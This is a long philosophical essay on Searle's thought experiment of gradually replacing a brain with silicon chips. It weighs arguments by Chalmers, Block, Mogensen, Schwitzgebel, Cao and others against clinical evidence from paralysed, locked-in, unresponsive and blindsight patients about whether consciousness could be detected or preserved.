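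Chalmers's definition of isomorphs has a loophole that Searle didn't use. It requires a description only detailed enough to determine a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. Someone who can't move at all has hardly any, so a very crude description, with one component that never produces an output, would be enough. That description fits both patients equally well, so they would count as isomorphs if the definition is taken literally.

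Chalmers can close the loophole by insisting that function be compared at the level of neurons. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker suggests another remedy, which Ian Phillips (2020) explains in connection with brains in vats in a review of *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*. It is to ask what would happen if the brain became part of a normal body without any change to its internal workings. The paralysed patient would start talking, and the unconscious patient would not.

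### Block's reply to Tye

Michael Tye, a contributor to *Blockheads!*, thinks that a person would stay conscious if silicon chips replaced their neurons one by one, but that a system in which a billion people with radios do the work of a brain would not be conscious. He concludes that a system's experience depends on its history as well as its functional organization. In his reply, Block complains that Tye appeals to "plausibility" at every crucial point, and counts ten uses of the word and its variants.

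Block also cites people who are paralysed on one side of the body but deny it. He takes them as evidence against the idea, which he attributes to both Chalmers and Tye, that there can't be a "massive disconnect between phenomenology and belief about phenomenology", where "phenomenology" means what experience is like. If actual people can be so wrong about their experience, Joe's case is less incredible.

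Denial of paralysis is not an ideal example, because someone who insists that a paralysed arm has just moved is wrong about the arm but might be right about how it felt. Denial of blindness is closer to Joe's case, since those patients seem to be wrong about whether they are having visual experiences at all. Chalmers's answer, that such people's reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not, applies to both conditions.

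Block disputed that answer in 2023, as Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Joe's judgements about his own experience are completely wrong, so it is natural to say that something in him has malfunctioned. Chalmers denies this because Joe functions exactly as a healthy person does. But this defines malfunction purely in terms of functional organization, and whether organization is all that matters is what is in dispute. Block is right that Chalmers can't settle the matter by definition. Still, as Mogensen remarks, there is something bizarre about Joe, and Chalmers may be able to find a better way to say what it is.

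Anyone, including Searle, can use these two points, but Block's wider view fits a patient whose experience is fading much better than Searle's does. Pautz and Stoljar explain in their *Introduction* to the volume that Block is a functionalist about belief but thinks experience probably depends on biology. He can therefore say that Joe believes the uniforms look bright because Joe still has the right functional organization, even though the biological basis of the experience is disappearing. Searle can't separate belief from experience as neatly, since he thinks beliefs depend on a connection with consciousness.

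Block also allows that someone could have an experience without judging that they have it. A patient known as GK has a brain injury that stops him from reporting an object on his left when there is another on his right. When GK says he sees no face on the left, the brain area that responds to faces is almost as active as when he says he sees one. Block thinks GK may be having an experience of a face that he can't know about. If so, experience and judgement are less closely linked than Chalmers supposes, although Joe's case is the reverse, since he makes judgements without the matching experience.

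Block still isn't confident that a silicon patient would lose consciousness. He says that the system of a billion people has no experience because it lacks the necessary biological mechanisms. But as Pautz and Stoljar point out, he doesn't draw the same conclusion about Commander Data, an android with a silicon brain. He thinks we have no idea how to find rational grounds for believing either that Data is conscious or that he isn't, and he admits that this is in tension with his biological view.

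### Mogensen's borderline patient

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, tries to show how Robot could lack consciousness without Joe being wrong about anything. He suggests that there may be no definite answer to whether some of the systems in the middle are conscious.

He compares the replacement to admirers replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point it would be neither clearly true nor clearly false that a bronze stood on the pedestal, but the statue would never become a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, the person at the start definitely has a vivid experience of the basketball game. Later it is indefinite whether the system has that experience, and by the end it definitely doesn't. It never definitely has a dimmer one. Joe is therefore not a conscious subject who mistakes pink for red.

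If one accepts that borderline statements are neither true nor false, consciousness doesn't vanish at a single step either. One couldn't truly say of any neuron that the person was conscious before its replacement and not afterwards. Joe will still insist that he is conscious, but so will Robot. Chalmers's generalization is about how well conscious people judge their experience, so it doesn't cover someone who is not definitely conscious.

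This reply needs two assumptions. One is that consciousness can have borderline cases. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since it seems that either there is something it is like to be Joe or there isn't. Mogensen replies that people evolved gradually from single cells, and that it is hard to believe in a sharp line between the last unconscious ancestor and the first conscious one. He also points out that "brain activity" is obviously vague, so anyone who identifies experience with a kind of brain activity should expect experience to be vague too.

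The other assumption, which Mogensen calls neural holism, is that the brain activity involved in hearing, for example, is conscious only as part of a larger pattern spread across the brain. He needs this assumption because surgeons might first replace all the neurons that carry visual information. If the remaining neurons were enough for hearing and thought, Joe would definitely be conscious and definitely not be seeing, yet he would still insist that he could see. Under neural holism, all of Joe's experience depends on whether the whole pattern, including the part in silicon, still counts as brain activity. Mogensen explains in his 2024 working paper of the same title that ordinary blindness is different. When injury destroys the visual cortex, the larger pattern contains no visual information, so a person can be fully conscious without seeing.

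Some neuroscientists think that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, which would undermine neural holism. Mogensen answers that such theories also cast doubt on Chalmers's assumption that people have reliable access to their own experience. This reply still challenges Chalmers's argument, but it would again make Joe, the subject of Chalmers's thought experiment, wrong about what he sees.

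Searle could use only part of this defence. Mogensen lists him among the philosophers who deny that consciousness has borderline cases. Searle thinks that the brain causes experience, and vagueness in how we describe a cause needn't make its effect vague. For example, a slope may be a borderline case of a hill, but a ball either rolls down it or doesn't. Searle is closer to Mogensen on holism, since by 2000 he was describing perceptions as "bumps or forms or features in the unified field of consciousness". But neural holism conflicts with his 1992 story, in which the patient loses sight first and otherwise stays clear-headed enough to be horrified.

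Mogensen also has a version for people who think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On that view, there is one neuron whose replacement ends the experience, and Mogensen argues that this is less absurd than Chalmers thinks. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing the pencil more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no longer a sentence on the page. Perhaps the physical basis of an experience can weaken in the same way, while the uniforms go on looking bright red until the experience stops. Joe would have nothing to notice, provided that people usually learn about their experience by attending to what it presents. As for experience blinking on and off, Mogensen notes that ordinary consciousness may consist of separate frames, with gaps that go unnoticed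 because the subject isn't conscious during them.

This version fits Searle's denial of borderline cases and his remark in the 1997 review that a brain has enough causal power to get us over the "threshold of consciousness". Silicon might have none of that power, and the patient might fall below the threshold when a single additional neuron was replaced.

Mogensen discusses Sebastián and Martínez's attempt to show mathematically how experience might end so suddenly. In their model, *H* stands for how vivid experience is and *L* for the number of active neurons, on a scale that must include negative values. They suppose that vividness changes over time according to the equation d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵. Vividness is steady when the right-hand side equals zero. The stable level is 1 when *L* is 0, about 0.85 when *L* is −0.2, and about 0.71 when *L* is −0.25. When *L* falls below −0.25,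 the only steady level is zero, so losing a few more neurons makes experience collapse from a fairly high level to nothing.

Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that *H* still passes through every value on its way down, so experience fades after all, although the equation doesn't determine how quickly. If the collapse took a fraction of a second, Joe would be badly wrong only for that long, which is much easier to accept than his being badly wrong for a whole evening at a basketball game. But the vividness would have dropped by more than a quarter before the collapse, and he would have failed to notice that too.

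If Searle adopted a threshold, he could keep the final stage of the second outcome, in which the body goes on talking but nobody is conscious. But he would have to give up his description of the patient's experience slowly shrinking to nothing.

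## How anyone could tell which outcome had occurred

Searle told Pylyshyn that whether silicon could do the brain's work was an empirical question that somebody would have to test, but the silicon brain story makes it hard to see how. Suppose the surgeons have replaced the whole brain, and the patient thanks them and asks for a glass of water. The patient would do this whether their mind had survived or the chips were only keeping up the behaviour, and further questions wouldn't show which had happened.

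If the patient never moves again, the doctors may wrongly conclude that the mind has gone, as they do in Searle's third outcome. They are judging by the patient's stillness, which would be the same if the patient had died.

Searle expected "empirically minded philosophers" to complain that nobody could check the facts he was describing. He replies that they use "empirical" in two senses. It can mean a fact about how the world happens to be, as opposed to a fact of logic or mathematics, or it can mean a fact that any competent observer can test. For example, some birds navigate by the earth's magnetic field, and perhaps they feel something as they do so. Whether they feel anything is a fact about the birds, but no standard test would tell us what the feeling is like.

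This reply defends the story against the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't provide a test. To tell which outcome has occurred, Searle relies on indirect methods, which he thinks are good enough in most cases.

### Searle's dog and the factor x

Searle is completely convinced that his dog is conscious, and he thinks its behaviour is only half of his evidence. He can also see that the dog has eyes, ears and skin, and that these work roughly as his own do. If you pinch its skin, for example, the dog reacts as a pinched animal should. Its behaviour counts as evidence of consciousness because it seems to have the same sort of cause as his own.

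Searle calls the principle behind this "same causes-same effects, and similar causes-similar effects" and says people rely on it throughout science and daily life. Neurophysiology textbooks, for example, compare a cat's colour vision with a human's without first proving that cats have minds. They can do this because scientists know how the two visual systems are alike and how they differ.

Anatomy could sometimes reveal a difference in experience that doesn't show in behaviour. Philosophers have long asked whether some people might see green where others see red, even though everyone uses the words in the same way. Searle says that if scientists found people whose red and green receptors were reversed, and wired to the rest of the visual system in the right way, that would be overwhelming evidence of such a difference. Finding no such people would be solid evidence that things look much the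 same to everyone with normal colour vision.

Dogs are an easy case, but Searle has no idea whether fleas, grasshoppers, crabs or snails are conscious. He imagines how neurophysiologists might find out. Suppose they discovered that removing some feature of the human nervous system, which he calls *x*, always made a person unconscious, and that restoring it always brought consciousness back. Suppose they also found *x* in monkeys and dogs but not in amoebae. If snakes had *x* and mites did not, it would be reasonable to conclude that snakes are conscious and that mites merely react to stimuli in simple, automatic ways.

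Searle thinks it much more likely that consciousness has many different physiological forms than just one. He offers *x* only to show that scientists could have objective evidence about a subjective state.

### Trying the method on the chips

The patient with a silicon brain would pass the test Searle uses to judge that his dog is conscious, because the patient still has human eyes, ears and skin, and reacts normally to a pinch. Only someone who knew about the operation, or heard the chips rattling in the patient's skull, would have any reason to doubt that the patient was conscious.

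Once observers know about the chips, the principle of similar causes gives them no clear answer, because it doesn't specify which similarities between chips and neurons matter. If the chips pass on the same signals as neurons, a functionalist will say they are similar in the way that matters, but someone who suspects that consciousness depends on the chemistry of living cells will disagree. The question hardly arises with a dog, because its brain resembles a human one in both signaling and chemistry.

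Searching for *x* doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose *x* is a chemical process in certain brainstem cells, and the surgeons confirm that nothing of the kind happens in the chips. Searle says that his method gives "sufficient but not necessary conditions" for attributing a mind to something. Finding *x* in an animal is good evidence that the animal is conscious, but its absence from a silicon brain doesn't prove that the brain is unconscious. Similarly, a car with an empty petrol tank may still run on a battery. Searle is quite confident that his table, computer, fountain pen and tape recorder are unconscious, but he accepts that neither he nor anyone else can prove it.

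This is awkward for what he says about mites, since he suggests inferring that they are unconscious partly because they lack *x*. He adds that in a real experiment scientists would look for independent evidence that a simple mechanism explained the animal's behaviour. But that evidence would not help with the silicon patient. The engineers could explain everything the patient says from their circuit diagrams, without mentioning experience. By Searle's own account, neuroscientists could in principle do the same for a living brain, and nobody would conclude that living people are unconscious.

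The silicon patient would also lack the signs that the on-off experiment relies on. Scientists would discover *x* by removing it and watching people stop responding, then restoring it and hearing them say that they had been unconscious. But if a chip took over the job of *x* in controlling behaviour, the patient would go on talking when surgeons disconnected the living tissue. When they reconnected it, the patient would remember the whole conversation, because the chips would have stored the memories that neurons normally store. The experiment would give the same result whether the chip caused consciousness, as *x* did, or only kept the patient talking and forming memories.

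To do better, scientists would have to know how *x* produces consciousness, not merely that it does. Searle assumes this kind of knowledge in his story about the unhappy robots, whose engineers know which hardware will cause consciousness. He also says that finding the necessary conditions of consciousness would take a much richer theory than anyone can now imagine. Until someone has such a theory, his method works best on creatures built like us, and the silicon patient is built differently.

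### Guillain-Barré syndrome and locked-in patients

Doctors have better evidence about people who are conscious but can't move, since such people exist and some recover. Searle mentions Guillain-Barré syndrome, whose sufferers he describes as "completely paralyzed, but also fully conscious". The immune system attacks the nerves that connect the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body, but the brain is usually unharmed, which makes the syndrome a good example for his purposes.

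But he describes the worst cases as though they were typical. Doets, Verboon and colleagues (2018), in *Regional variation of Guillain-Barré syndrome*, followed 925 patients in eighteen countries. Only 19% ever needed a ventilator. At their weakest, the patients had a median muscle strength score of 44, where 60 is full strength. According to *Triggers of Guillain–Barré Syndrome*, which draws on the same international project, 76% couldn't walk unaided at their worst. The illness is serious, but most of these patients could still speak or move.

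The project may have missed some of the sickest patients. Hughes (2024), in *Guillain‐Barré syndrome*, points out that it included only about a third of the cases in Denmark, and that these were milder on average. He also confirms that the illness can leave a person completely paralysed and dependent on a ventilator within a few days. So Searle's description fits some patients, but far from most.

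In rare cases, doctors have nearly made the mistake in Searle's story. *A Case of Acute Motor Axonal Neuropathy Mimicking Brain Death* (Ravikumar, Poysophon et al., 2016) describes a man of sixty who went into hospital short of breath and grew weaker by the day. By the fifth day, he couldn't move his limbs or breathe on his own. His pupils didn't react to light, and he didn't gag or cough. His doctor feared he might be brain dead, and the staff told his family he would most likely not survive.

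The next day he moved to a specialist unit, where the doctors were puzzled because nothing in his history or scans suggested a catastrophic brain injury. They recorded the electrical activity of his brain for twenty-four hours with an electroencephalogram (EEG) and found normal rhythms that changed in response to stimulation. Blood was still flowing to his brain. The complete loss of movement and reflexes lasted a week. On the twenty-seventh day, he began to follow commands with his mouth and tongue, and six months after falling ill he could sit in a chair and mouth words.

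The EEG makes it likely that this man was conscious for at least some of that week, but Ravikumar and colleagues don't report what he remembered of it. A similar patient may have been unconscious as well as paralysed. *Lessons from a Severe Case of Fulminant Guillain–Barré Syndrome* (Saunders, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a man of thirty-eight who lost all his brainstem reflexes within two days of arriving at hospital and could walk independently about a year later. His brain was electrically active too, but the activity didn't change when doctors stimulated him, a pattern associated with coma. The illness may also have affected his brainstem, which helps to keep people awake.

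The danger that Searle's doctors pose to their patient is real. James, Mohan and colleagues (2024), in *Guillain Barré Syndrome Mimicking Brain Death*, describe a 66-year-old woman with no brainstem or spinal responses, and warn that mistaking this condition for brain death could lead doctors to withdraw ventilation. *Quality improvement in the determination of death by neurologic criteria* advises doctors not to begin the assessment if they don't know what caused the patient's condition, or if an illness that mimics brain death may be present. Doctors therefore have to consider why the patient is unresponsive as well as the unresponsiveness itself, and Searle applies much the same rule when he judges whether his dog is conscious.

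One survivor, Zack Dunlap, tells almost exactly the story Searle imagined. He recalls hearing a doctor tell his parents that he was brain-dead, and says he was angry because he couldn't let anyone know that he was aware. *Incoherence in the Brain Death Guideline Regarding Brain Blood Flow Testing* examines his case and compares him with the one or two surgical patients in a thousand who wake under general anaesthetic and remember it afterwards. But this is one man's recollection of a time when he was gravely ill, and nobody could check then whether he was aware.

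People with locked-in syndrome provide firmer evidence because they can still communicate. The usual cause is a stroke in the brainstem that stops nearly all voluntary movement but spares blinking and some eye movement. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir while locked in, by blinking his left eyelid as an assistant recited the alphabet. Nobody who reads it can doubt that he was conscious. But blinking is still behaviour, and observers have much less evidence about a patient who can no longer do even that.

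### Looking for awareness in unresponsive patients

Since Searle wrote, researchers have found ways to look for awareness in people who show no outward sign of it after severe brain injury. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, traces much of this work to a 2006 report by Adrian Owen and colleagues on a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, which means awake but unaware. Owen's team put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. The same areas of her brain became active as in healthy volunteers who imagined these activities.

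The largest study of this kind is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2024). Six centres tested 353 adults with disorders of consciousness. Staff first examined each patient at the bedside. Researchers then gave instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" while recording brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), EEG or both.

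| What the bedside examination suggested | Patients | Brain response to commands |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Some awareness, but no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Of the 241 patients who didn't visibly follow commands, 60 did so in the scanner or on the EEG, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of one in four. But many of the 241 had already shown some awareness, for example by following things with their eyes. Among those who seemed entirely unconscious, the figure was one in five.

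More than 60% of the patients who followed commands at the bedside showed no response on the brain tests, as the bottom row of the table shows. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tasks are harder than squeezing a hand, because the patient has to remember the instruction and concentrate for several minutes. Hawkins mentions a patient who failed such a test but later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Doctors can therefore conclude little from a negative result, and the absence of *x* would be similarly uninformative.

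The positive results also need to be read with care. The six centres used different methods and selected patients differently, and the share of unresponsive patients with a positive result ranged from 2% to 45% across centres. In patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG results agreed little better than chance. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* describes a smaller study that used light to measure oxygen in the brain's blood and found signs of awareness in 7 of 50 unresponsive patients.

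*False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following* (Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues, November 2026) applied ten published EEG analyses to recordings from hundreds of hospital patients who had been given no command, to measure how often the analyses would find a response anyway. Seven of them gave positive results for between 0% and 6.9% of patients, and the other three for between 14% and 23%. The same three gave positive results for 12% to 27% of patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest.

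Bodien and colleagues cite one of those three analyses, from 2011, among the methods for their own centres, so some of their sixty positive results may be false. That analysis can't account for all of them, since eleven of the sixty patients had only fMRI. The 2011 analysis wrongly treated measurements taken during a single command as independent of one another. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, false positives fell from 23% to under 1% in a new group of patients, and the analysis still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements.

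Even allowing for errors, these studies strongly suggest that some people who seem unconscious can hear and understand, which supports Searle's claim that consciousness doesn't require outward behaviour. A behaviourist might answer that imagining tennis on request is a response, and that the scanner makes it visible. Some patients may also be moving. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* concerns facial movements too small for doctors to notice. But these replies depend on counting hidden brain activity or unseen twitches as behaviour, and doctors at the bedside don't usually use the word that way.

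The evidence gives less support to Searle's own version, in which the paralysed patient has a silicon brain. An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, and an EEG detects the electrical activity of neurons. A silicon brain would produce neither signal, so the tests that saved the man with Guillain-Barré syndrome would have made Searle's doctors more confident in their mistake. If they monitored the chips instead, they might find a distinctive pattern whenever they asked the patient to imagine tennis. In a living brain, that pattern is evidence of awareness because it matches the pattern in volunteers who have the same kind of brain and can say what they were imagining. With silicon, the doctors would know that the chips were processing the request, but not whether the patient was consciously imagining anything.

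### Blindsight

Medicine has no close match for Searle's mindless patient, who behaves normally but has no experience. If such a person existed, nobody would have noticed. The nearest partial match is blindsight, which occurs in some people with damage to the main visual area of the brain. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when experimenters persuade them to guess, they can often point to a light there or say which way a line slopes much more accurately than chance.

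Searle cites a 1974 study of blindsight by Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues, but only in passing, when he remarks that a person might be aware of something unconsciously. He could have discussed it further, because in blindsight visual information seems to guide what people do without their having any visual experience.

The likeness is limited, though. Unlike someone who can see, a person with blindsight has to be coaxed into guessing, and wouldn't reach unprompted for a glass of water in their blind area even if they were thirsty. Above all, they say that they can't see, whereas Searle's patient says "I see a red object" as readily as anyone else. People with blindsight are also fully conscious in other ways, and can hear the question, wonder about it and feel foolish for guessing. Like Penfield's epileptic patients, they show that people can do a good deal without awareness, but they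 don't show that people could do everything without it.

Ned Block has imagined a person with blindsight who learns to prompt their own guesses until information about the blind area comes to mind unaided. This person would still say that they just knew what was there, and that it wasn't like seeing it.

Scientists discovered blindsight because what patients said didn't match what they could do. If the damage had also made them say that they could see, as the chips do in Searle's story, they would have seemed to have normal sight. Some researchers doubt that blindsight is unconscious and suspect that patients have faint visual experiences which they hesitate to describe as seeing. Researchers disagree about this even though the patients say they see nothing, and they would have much less evidence to work with if a patient reported normal vision.

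### Testing chips by replacement

Observers can't tell from outside, so a natural idea is to ask the person whose brain is changing. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed such a test in a TEDx talk and defended it in 2016 on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. She wanted a practical way to find out whether a machine made of a certain material could be conscious.

She imagines a patient in 2045 who is having an ageing brain upgraded. The patient stays awake while surgeons use a chip to replace a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness, such as part of the visual field. If that aspect of experience disappears, the patient will probably notice, which would be a sign that the chip is made of the wrong material. If engineers tried for years without producing a chip that worked, perhaps people should conclude that this material can't support consciousness. If the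 patient notices no loss, the material is suitable in principle, though a particular machine made from it might still be unconscious if it isn't organized in the right way.

The test would fail with Searle's trapped patient, who notices the loss but can't report it. Schneider considers a different danger, a "sham qualia chip" that makes patients believe they still have experiences they have lost. She replies that fooling someone about their own visual experience would take a great deal of extra work. The engineers would know they were doing it, so everyone else could find out, at least outside what she jokingly calls a "zombie dictatorship".

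Schwitzgebel answered that he wasn't sure a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. His doubt is reasonable because engineers who wanted to replace part of the visual cortex would naturally try to make a chip that sent the rest of the brain the same signals as the old tissue. If silicon can't cause experience, a chip that did this perfectly would be a sham, even if nobody had meant to deceive anyone.

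A complaint from the patient would be hard to interpret too. Suppose the patient reports a blind patch after the operation. If the patient's speech and judgement depend on the signals they receive, the most likely explanation is that the chip is sending the wrong ones. Badly connected living tissue might have the same effect. Schneider expects that real chips won't copy neurons exactly, so she has reason to expect such complaints. But the complaints would show that the chips don't do the neurons' job, which engineers could discover by measuring the signals.

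In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel raises a related objection to Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement. The argument is meant to persuade people who don't believe Robot, the fully silicon system, when it says it has vivid experiences. But Chalmers expects those same people to find it incredible that someone halfway along the series could be wrong in saying the same thing.

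Schwitzgebel asks why anyone should trust the halfway subject. A system that differs from Robot by a single neuron surely deserves no more trust than Robot does. One could start with the ordinary person and extend trust towards the silicon end, or start with Robot and extend distrust towards the human end, and the set-up gives no reason to stop at any particular point in either direction. Insisting that true introspection, the awareness people have of their own minds, can never be wrong doesn't help, because a doubter will then ask whether the halfway subject is introspecting at all or only producing the words.

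Schwitzgebel also explains how the mistake could arise, using what he admits is a cartoon of how introspection works. In it, one part of the brain detects what a person is experiencing by sending queries to the other parts, such as a query to the visual area about whether an experience of red is occurring. If surgeons have replaced the visual area with silicon that sends back exactly the signal living tissue would have sent, the person concludes that they are seeing red, whether or not they are. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green. It wouldn't be surprising if someone with excellent eyesight mistakenly said that the tree was green.

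This answers Chalmers's complaint that nothing is wrong with Joe, his subject with a partly silicon brain, that could explain so large an error. The part of Joe that judges his experience may be working perfectly but receiving misleading information. The same example applies to Schneider's patient, who has a silicon visual area and an otherwise living brain.

A defender of Chalmers could reply that this explanation would also give people reason to doubt their own judgements about experience. In an ordinary brain, the part that judges experience relies only on the signal, so it would make the same judgement if the experience were missing. A doubter can answer that the signal and the experience go together in living brains, so the judgement is normally right, just as a fuel gauge is reliable while the sensor in the tank is working. But a driver can check the gauge by looking in the tank, whereas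 nobody has a second way to check whether a signal comes with an experience.

Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers that material probably doesn't matter, but for a different reason. He argues that if the universe contains many kinds of intelligent alien, it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were among the few made of the right material for consciousness. He objects only that a doubter has no reason to be persuaded by what a partly silicon subject says. Searle would have to agree, because speech is a kind of behaviour, and he thinks behaviour is evidence of a mind only when it has the right sort of cause.

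Having the operation oneself would not give anyone else the missing evidence. A doubter who was still conscious with a silicon brain would have excellent grounds for giving up the doubt, and would presumably say so. But other doubters would hear the same report if the operation had preserved the patient's behavior and ended their consciousness.

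## How later biological views of consciousness judge Searle's stance

Searle never explained how the surgeons' chips worked or what it is about neurons that produces consciousness. Later philosophers and neuroscientists who suspect that consciousness depends on biology have worked on both questions. Some doubt that a chip could do what a neuron does. Others accept the chip for the sake of argument but think that experience might still disappear.

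### Whether a chip could do a neuron's work

Functionalists usually rely on multiple realizability, the claim that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind, such as pain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). In 1967 Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that different creatures share psychological states in this way. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, thinks this was much less likely than it seemed, because a part's function limits what can perform it.

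Real neurons do much more than take in electrical signals and send one out, which is all they do in the usual thought experiment. One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). It passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Neurons also use the molecule ATP as a signal, as well as for energy. A single branch of a neuron can produce its own small spikes and release chemicals nearby with hardly any effect on the rest of the cell. Other brain cells, called astrocytes, help regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they control the startle response. Neurons also change as they work, and Cao counts these internal changes as part of a neuron's output because they alter how it responds later.

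Chalmers's version of the operation already lets chips replace other brain cells and gives them devices for handling chemical signals. Cao's examples don't make his version incoherent, but they make the chip's job much harder. She points out that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, so a device small and fast enough to replace a neuron might be physically impossible. She compares this to a green brain. A brain's colour has no function, but the laws of nature probably don't allow any collection of green materials to do everything a brain does.

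Cao is writing about function, not consciousness, and she says that her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organization always brings the same experience. If she is right, the principle may be true and still not apply to silicon, because no silicon system would have the right organization. She also grants that the laws of nature may not matter to someone who only wants to analyse mental terms. Her argument therefore does not affect Searle's argument against behaviourism, which requires only that his story be coherent.

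Peter Godfrey-Smith says Cao changed his mind about the importance of biological detail. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he argues that the idea of a perfect functional copy doesn't really make sense. Two processes that coincide in a brain might happen a millisecond apart in the copy. Hardly anyone would care about this difference, but it would be real. He expects such differences to accumulate, both inside the head and in behaviour, as more chips go in. If so, the system no longer works exactly as before, and there is no reason to assume that experience stays the same. It might change a little at first and then a lot.

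When Godfrey-Smith gave the paper as a talk, Chalmers replied with an argument from *The Conscious Mind*. Random noise affects what neurons do, so a living brain could have responded slightly differently on any occasion. A copy whose response falls within the brain's own range of variation has done as well as the brain could reliably do. Chalmers wrote that, for duplicating our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing".

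This works only if the chips copy the pattern of the noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron passes on a signal after 9 to 11 milliseconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. A chip that always takes 10.9 milliseconds stays within the range. A chain of ten neurons takes about 100 milliseconds, because the long and short delays tend to cancel out, but a chain of ten chips takes 109 every time. The neurons would be that slow less than once in a billion runs. So chips that each stay within a neuron's normal range can together behave in a way that neurons almost never would. Chips that varied their delays at random, as neurons do, would avoid the problem.

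With chips like that, the accumulation of small differences is no longer much of an objection. Two runs of the same living brain from the same starting point would also diverge, and nobody thinks this removes experience. Godfrey-Smith's better answer is that neurons keep changing how they respond, because of both their own activity and the biological processes around them. A chip might imitate a neuron perfectly on the day of the operation and behave quite differently from it a year later. To keep up, it would have to reproduce those other processes too, which would make it much more like a cell than an ordinary chip is.

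Seth adds an example in which a neuron's signals depend on its need to stay alive. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of reactive oxygen species, chemicals that would damage them. A chip doesn't face that danger, but to send the same signals it would have to behave as if it did.

Silicon can be hard to copy in the same way. Seth describes early work by Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to configure circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some of the circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the power supply. Others depended on room temperature, and Thompson tried to overcome this by evolving them in fridges set at different temperatures. Cao similarly argues that evolution has left the brain's functions entangled with one another and with the materials that carry them out. Thompson's circuits suggest that this entanglement comes from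 how a system developed, not from its being alive.

If preserving function means preserving it exactly, Cao and Godfrey-Smith rule out both the first outcome, in which the mind survives, and the second, in which only behaviour does. But Searle's doctors only hold up a red object and listen to the answer, and they wouldn't notice a delay of a few milliseconds. A patient with slightly inaccurate chips could still seem "just fine" to them. Godfrey-Smith has also weakened Chalmers's reason for denying that such a patient's experience might fade. So although he rejects the perfect copy, he makes it easier to defend a version of the second outcome that doesn't require one.

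Seth also comes close to Searle in thinking that intelligence and consciousness are probably independent, both logically and under the actual laws of nature. But he is more skeptical than Searle of imaginary cases. If there are good reasons to think nobody could build a silicon copy of a brain, he says, imagining one won't tell us much about the world we live in. This objection counts more against Chalmers, who draws a conclusion about natural law, than against Searle's original argument.

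### Function kept and experience lost

In his reply to Tye, Ned Block mentions several of these complications, such as chemicals that spread slowly through the fluid between cells and molecules that pass directly from one neuron to the next. But he then grants Chalmers that chips could duplicate the function of neurons, because he thinks it begs the question to assume that experience stays the same whenever function does.

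In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block distinguishes between a role, which is a pattern of what causes what, and its realizer, which is whatever carries out that role. Electronic circuits, relays and gears can all add two numbers and get the same sum. Block asks whether consciousness, unlike addition, depends on how a system carries out its computations as well as on which ones it carries out.

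Block says that he is "not a substrate dependence person" and that what matters for consciousness is the mechanism. Our neurons use ions such as calcium and potassium, but he allows that a similar mechanism might work with different ions, or perhaps even in silicon. Carroll illustrates the point with an abacus, which adds by a different process from a computer's whether it is made of iron or wood. On this view, the chips in Searle's thought experiment might preserve the patient's mind if they worked much as neurons do, but might not if they only calculated what the neurons would have done.

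Block is unsure whether the mechanism matters. He says we have to judge whether an unfamiliar being is conscious by extrapolating from ourselves, and we could extrapolate either from our computations or from the mechanisms beneath them. He gives each view a probability of 50%. Searle also admitted that he couldn't rule out a conscious silicon brain, but he called the idea absurd, which he wouldn't have done if he had thought the chances were even.

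Block also describes what may be a real case of unusual experience behind normal behaviour. Searle had considered what it would show if scientists found people whose red and green receptors were reversed, and Martine Nida-Rümelin later drew attention to pseudonormal vision, which may be such a case. The two kinds of cone mainly responsible for seeing red and green normally contain different pigments. In one inherited form of colour blindness, both kinds contain the first pigment, and in another, both contain the second. Someone who inherited both conditions would have the pigments swapped and could still tell red from green. Block thinks there are probably many such people. If certain assumptions about the wiring behind the cones are correct, they see red things as other people see green ones, though he says nobody has a way to test this.

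People whose cone pigments were swapped would support Searle against a behaviourist, because they would act much like everyone else while having different experiences. They would be less help against Chalmers, because the nerve cells behind their cones respond differently to a ripe tomato, so the difference in experience comes with a difference in brain activity.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory makes a firmer prediction about simulated brains. It measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is high when a system's parts do different things but influence one another so much that the whole generates more information than the parts do separately. Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains why two systems can perform the same function but differ in Φ.

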